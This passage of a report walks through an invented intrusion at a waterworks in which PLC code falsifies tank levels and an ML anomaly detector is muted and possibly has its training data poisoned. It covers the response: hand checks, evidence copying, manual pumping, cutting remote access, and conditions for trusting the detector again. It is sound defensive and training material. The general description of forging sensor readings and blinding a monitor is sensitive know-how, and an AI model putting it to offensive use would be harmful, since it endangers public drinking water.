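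The operator can now work out how long the tank will last. The pumps need at least 1.50 metres of water, and at the night rate the level would take seven hours to fall that far. But people start to get up at about 06:00, and the tank will then lose 60 centimetres an hour, so it will reach the limit soon after 07:00. If the pumps then lose pressure, untreated groundwater could seep into the pipes, as the FBI warns. The plant has nearly five hours, enough for a few checks. If it had only half an hour, the operator should start another filling pump before making any checks.

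NIST's OT guide recommends backup plans for radio, phone or email in case the main communication system fails. Here the main system works, but an intruder may be reading it, so the operator uses a landline and the paper list of phone numbers. Nobody sends an email, opens a repair ticket or posts in the staff chat, because an intruder who learns of the inquiry could delete logs or do the planned damage early.

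The same guide suggests naming a scribe, so the second operator starts a paper logbook. It also lists operations leaders and safety staff among the people to involve, so the operator immediately calls the plant manager and the process safety engineer. Under the escalation levels in the previous section, a display that disagrees with a gauge is enough reason to treat the detector as doubtful.

### Ruling out a faulty sensor

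A stuck level sensor is the most likely explanation at this stage. In its guide, CISA asks utilities to rule out ordinary causes, such as a misconfigured firewall, before they report an attack. The technician can check for a stuck sensor with a hand-held meter.

The sensor reports the level as an electric current, from 4 milliamps (mA) for an empty tank to 20 mA for a level of 4 metres:

current = 4 + 16 × level ÷ 4

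A level of 2.75 metres should give 15.0 mA, and 3.40 metres should give 17.6 mA. The technician measures 15.0 mA at the sensor's own terminals. The sensor is therefore correct, and the reading changes somewhere between those terminals and the screen.

| Explanation | Tape at 02:55 | Current at the sensor | Display |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hand gauge is stuck | 3.40 m | 17.6 mA | Correct |
| The level sensor is stuck | 2.75 m | 17.6 mA | Stays at 3.40 m |
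| Someone entered the wrong scale in the PLC | 2.75 m | 15.0 mA | Wrong, but falls as the tank empties |
| The PLC's input has failed | 2.75 m | 15.0 mA | Frozen, or shows a fault |
| Someone has falsified the level | 2.75 m | 15.0 mA | Anything the attacker chooses |
| **What the staff find** | 2.75 m | 15.0 mA | Wavers between 3.39 m and 3.41 m |

The wavering makes a failed input unlikely but doesn't rule it out. The team can only be sure by comparing the PLC's program with the approved copy, which takes longer, so they have to decide how to run the plant before they have the result. At 04:40 the technician finds added instructions in the program that replace the true level with a false one.

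### A detector that misses its tests

The security lead drives to the plant because an intruder may have taken over the remote access needed to log in from home. At the detector's console, the lead runs two recorded attacks through it as seeded tests, and neither raises an alert.

An intruder watching the console might notice the test, but this is less likely if the plant runs these tests every month, because one more would look routine.

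Two misses are evidence of an attack as well as of a broken detector. Suppose that, after the sensor check, the team puts the chance of an attack at 10%. An attacker would have muted the detector half the time, and it is out of order for harmless reasons 2% of the time. A working detector with 90% recall misses two independent samples 1% of the time. The chance of two misses is then 50.5% if there is an attack and about 3% if there isn't, so the chance of an attack becomes:

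0.10 × 0.505 ÷ (0.10 × 0.505 + 0.90 × 0.0298) = 65%

The inputs are guesses, but the team needn't argue about them because the result is so far above the 4% threshold in the previous section. Even if the detector had caught both samples, the team would still have had to explain the false display, since an attacker who only forges readings leaves the detector able to catch other attacks.

The official guides offer little help at this point. NIST's incident guide recommends monitoring security products themselves for tampering, failure or compromise. NIST's OT guide recommends regularly testing the detection process and considering what happens when a network sensor fails. Neither recommendation includes a procedure for an incident in which the detector has falsely reported that all is well. CISA's list of signs of an attack includes warnings from security software, but a utility in this position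 has received no warning. The decision to presume the detector compromised is therefore an inference.

### Saving evidence before a restart

At 03:08 the security lead phones the detector's supplier, who suggests restarting it. The lead declines because a restart might bring the alerts back but would also erase the computer's memory, which may hold the intruder's tools or settings that differ from those on disk.

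The detector retrains itself at 04:00 every night. Before copying anything, the lead photographs the settings screen, then pauses retraining and the automatic deletion of old files. The order of copying depends on how easily each item could be lost and how long it takes to copy. The times below assume a copying speed of 100 megabytes a second.

| Order | What to copy | Size | Time | Reason for its place |
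|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory of the detector's computer, including the model and settings in use | 32 GB | 5 minutes | A restart or power cut erases it |
| 2 | Settings and model files on disk, with all saved versions | 2 GB | Under a minute | An intruder can replace them in seconds |
| 3 | Logs from the detector, PLCs, firewall and modems | 5 GB | About a minute, once collected | Intruders often delete logs, and small devices overwrite theirs |
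| 4 | Raw sensor readings and recorded network traffic | 400 GB | Just over an hour | The recorder keeps only 72 hours |
| 5 | Training data | 2 TB | About five and a half hours | They should not change while retraining is paused |

If the traffic recorder can't stop overwriting old data, the lead should copy the oldest hours first. Someone also has to save the detector's software, because a model file may be useless without the software version that runs it. This follows from NIST's advice to consider what hardware and software people will need to read the evidence later.

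For each copy, the lead computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and the scribe records the hash in the logbook. A matching hash months later shows that the file has not changed since 03:10, but not that it was genuine then.

Collecting evidence should not delay making the plant safe. Where recording each action would affect safety or slow the response, NIST suggests reconstructing events later from video, logs and interviews. In this incident, the security lead can copy files while the operators work on the pumps, so collecting evidence causes little delay.

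### Filling the tank by hand

Once the process safety engineer has agreed to the method, the plant manager orders manual operation. The second operator turns the pumps' local switches from automatic to manual, so that the PLC can no longer start or stop them, and starts another filling pump. The tank has been losing 80 cubic metres an hour. The extra pump adds 120, so the level should rise by 10 centimetres an hour. The tape reads 2.65 metres at 03:25 and 2.75 an hour later.

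One operator also tests the chlorine with a hand kit every 30 minutes and sends a sample to the laboratory.

The FBI found that the harm in the July attacks depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual operation. A CISA alert describes "sustained manual operations", so some utilities had to operate manually for a long time. The invented plant needs two extra people on every shift to do this and would run short of rested staff within days. CISA's guide recommends joining a mutual aid network, through which utilities lend each other staff and equipment, and the plant has to join before it needs the help.

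### Testing the safety controller

At one American site, attackers left a PLC's normal program working but added instructions that overrode its safe operating limits, according to the FBI. A PLC can therefore keep running equipment normally after losing its protective functions.

The process safety engineer simulates a high chlorine reading at the safety controller, and the dosing pump stops. The technician then uses a clean laptop to compare the controller's program with an approved copy from the plant's safe. Both checks pass, but the operators continue the hand tests because an infected controller can pass a functional test, as the Petro Rabigh case showed.

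The ordinary PLC has a key switch, which is set to allow remote changes. The FBI recommends the "run" position, which blocks changes, but advises checking the program first because the switch also locks in whatever the PLC is running. The technician instead saves a copy of the program, turns the key to "run", and then checks the program. This is reasonable here because the pumps are on manual control, so a bad program can't affect them, and waiting would give the intruder more time to change it.

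### Which connections to cut

Cutting every connection at once would stop most intruders, but it would also leave the operators unable to see what the equipment is doing. The booster station, which keeps up the pressure on the far side of town, is 6 kilometres away and has no staff. NIST warns that disconnecting communications can affect operations and advises responders to understand and announce the effects.

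| Connection | What the plant loses without it | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's cellular modem on the filter PLC | Remote support | Removes the network cable and antenna at 04:05, but leaves the power on to keep the modem's log |
| Remote login from the office network | Managers' view from home | Blocks it at 04:05 |
| Link to the booster station | The only remote view of pressure there | Keeps it until someone with a radio arrives at 04:50, then cuts it |
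| Links between the PLCs and the control room | All displays and alarms | Keeps them, but checks important values by hand |

The team cuts remote access 40 minutes after ordering manual operation. Cutting access alerts the intruder and might set off hidden code, as responders feared at Petro Rabigh. With the pumps on manual control, neither the intruder nor the code can empty the tank. However, the intruder could use those 40 minutes to attack the filters. A plant that needs hours to prepare for manual operation should probably cut remote access first.

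Some responders prefer to leave an intruder connected and watch. NIST accepts that this can produce evidence, but warns that the attacker may gain more access in the meantime and advises consulting lawyers first. A waterworks has little to gain from watching an intruder while its tank level is falling.

### Calling the authorities

The plant manager first calls the state agency that regulates drinking water. The pressure never fell and the chlorine tests are normal, so the manager and the agency agree that customers do not need to boil their water. They will reconsider if the laboratory result is abnormal.

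The plant next calls CISA's 24-hour centre and the local FBI office. CISA's guide also suggests telling the EPA, the equipment supplier's security team and the insurer. The FBI will want a plan of the office and plant networks and the name of someone who can consent to an investigation. Its specialist team can reach any site in the continental United States within 24 hours of activation.

The FBI asks for the model and serial numbers of affected PLCs and for any unfamiliar network addresses. These details can help other utilities, because outside contractors had given several July victims similar network setups. A plant can keep its PLCs' model and serial numbers on one printed sheet.

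### Restoring the plant before the detector

The plant can restore automatic control before the detector, because automatic control requires correct PLC programs and displays but doesn't depend on the detector. NIST advises checking backups for signs of compromise before using them, and the FBI gives the same advice about PLC programs.

Last week's backup contains the false-level instructions, so the technician loads the five-month-old approved copy from the safe and re-enters the two legitimate changes made since then. To test the result, the technician disconnects the sensor and feeds the PLC a current of 12 mA. The display correctly shows 2.00 metres.

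The pumps return to automatic control after 36 hours. Fixed rules about which machines may communicate now stand in for the detector, and a person reads the results twice a shift.

The team rebuilds the detector on a new computer, with fresh software from the supplier and new administrator accounts. NIST mentions replacing all the compromised hardware as a last resort against a very sophisticated intruder whose methods are not fully known. One computer costs so little that the plant can replace it without first finding out whether this intruder fits that description. Choosing which version of the model to install is harder, because it depends on when the detector stopped being trustworthy.

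### Searching the doubtful period

The copied files and logs give several possible starting dates:

| Evidence | Days before the incident |
|---|---|
| Someone doubled the detector's alarm threshold | 11 |
| The detector last passed a seeded test | 19 |
| Someone logged in to the supplier's modem without a known reason | 26 |
| The modem's surviving log begins | 40 |

The higher threshold explains why the detector missed the tests, but the intruder could have poisoned the training data at any time after the first unexplained login, so the suspect period should start there. The team therefore restores a model saved 33 days before the incident and excludes all later data from training.

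It then searches the whole 26 days without relying on any detector. The stored tank levels are little use alone because they came from the altered PLC, but operators wrote down the hand gauge reading once a shift, which gives 78 readings to compare with the stored values. The comparison takes one person less than three hours. On three nights the stored level was 10 to 20 centimetres too high, so the intruder had probably rehearsed the attack. The electricity company's hourly records for the pumps offer another check.

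The firewall logs show 14 occasions when a computer loaded a program onto a PLC. Eleven match work orders. The other three came through the supplier's modem, and one of them went to the booster station.

NIST warns that responders who examine only the known targets may leave an attack running elsewhere. The team checks all nine of the plant's PLCs and finds altered instructions at the booster station too. The FBI says that in July a real organisation found discrepancies in its PLC programs at several sites.

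Recorded network traffic covers only the last 72 hours, so nobody can establish exactly what the intruder did in the first three weeks. The team records this as unknown.

### Conditions for relying on the detector again

NIST advises declaring recovery over only when an incident meets set criteria. It gives no criteria for a detector, so the following conditions are this report's inference. The team writes them down before the rebuilt detector starts, so that it is harder for tired people to relax them later.

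1. The team has closed every known route into the plant network and replaced every account with rights over the detector.
2. The model, settings and training data match hashes recorded before the doubtful period.
3. The detector catches at least 33 of 40 varied seeded samples, including false levels for every tank.
4. For 30 days, hand readings every four hours agree with the displays to within 5 centimetres, or someone has explained the difference.
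5. The search of the doubtful period is complete, and the team has listed what it could not explain.
6. The security lead and the process safety engineer both sign.

If the samples are independent, a detector with 90% recall meets the third condition about 96% of the time, while one whose recall has fallen to 70% meets it about 6% of the time. The hand readings take about an hour a day, or 30 hours in all, which is a burden for a small plant. A plant with an independent pressure sensor on the tank could take fewer readings.

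During the 30 days, staff keep the detector at the doubtful level. If the detector fails a condition, the team looks for the cause and restarts the 30-day period.

Once the detector has met all six conditions, the plant continues the monthly seeded tests and one hand reading per shift. NIST observes that organisations once finished most responses within a day or two but now often need weeks or months. This plant restores its pumps in a day and a half and relies on its detector again after about five weeks.

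### A 90-minute exercise

NIST's *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack* (2026), a draft guide for manufacturers, also uses attack scenarios to develop response and recovery methods. A waterworks can rehearse the invented incident in 90 minutes while a separate crew runs the plant. The process safety engineer can stop the exercise at any time.

1. **Start.** The exercise leader gives an operator a card with a gauge reading that disagrees with the display. The operator fetches the tape and measures the real tank.
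2. **15 minutes.** The operator phones everyone on the paper list, beginning each call with "This is an exercise." The leader records who answers and removes the plant manager from the game, so that the deputy has to decide.
3. **30 minutes.** The technician shows where to measure the sensor's current and receives a card with the result. In some exercises the card should reveal a faulty sensor, so that staff don't learn to expect an attack every time.
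4. **40 minutes.** The security lead sends one real seeded sample through the detector, then receives a card stating that it missed two.
5. **50 minutes.** The leader, playing the supplier, recommends a restart. The security lead has to explain what to copy first and find an empty disk large enough to hold it.
6. **60 minutes.** The operators walk to the pumps and point to each switch they would turn, without touching it. The others decide which connections to cut and who must be in place beforehand.
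7. **75 minutes.** Everyone goes through the logbook in order of time. Each delay gets a name and a date for fixing it.

The main result is the time from the first card until someone reaches the right pump, plus travel time for anyone who would have been at home. In the invented incident, this total was 75 minutes, and the tank allowed nearly five hours. A plant whose tank can empty in 40 minutes needs to let the operator start the pump before the phone calls are finished.
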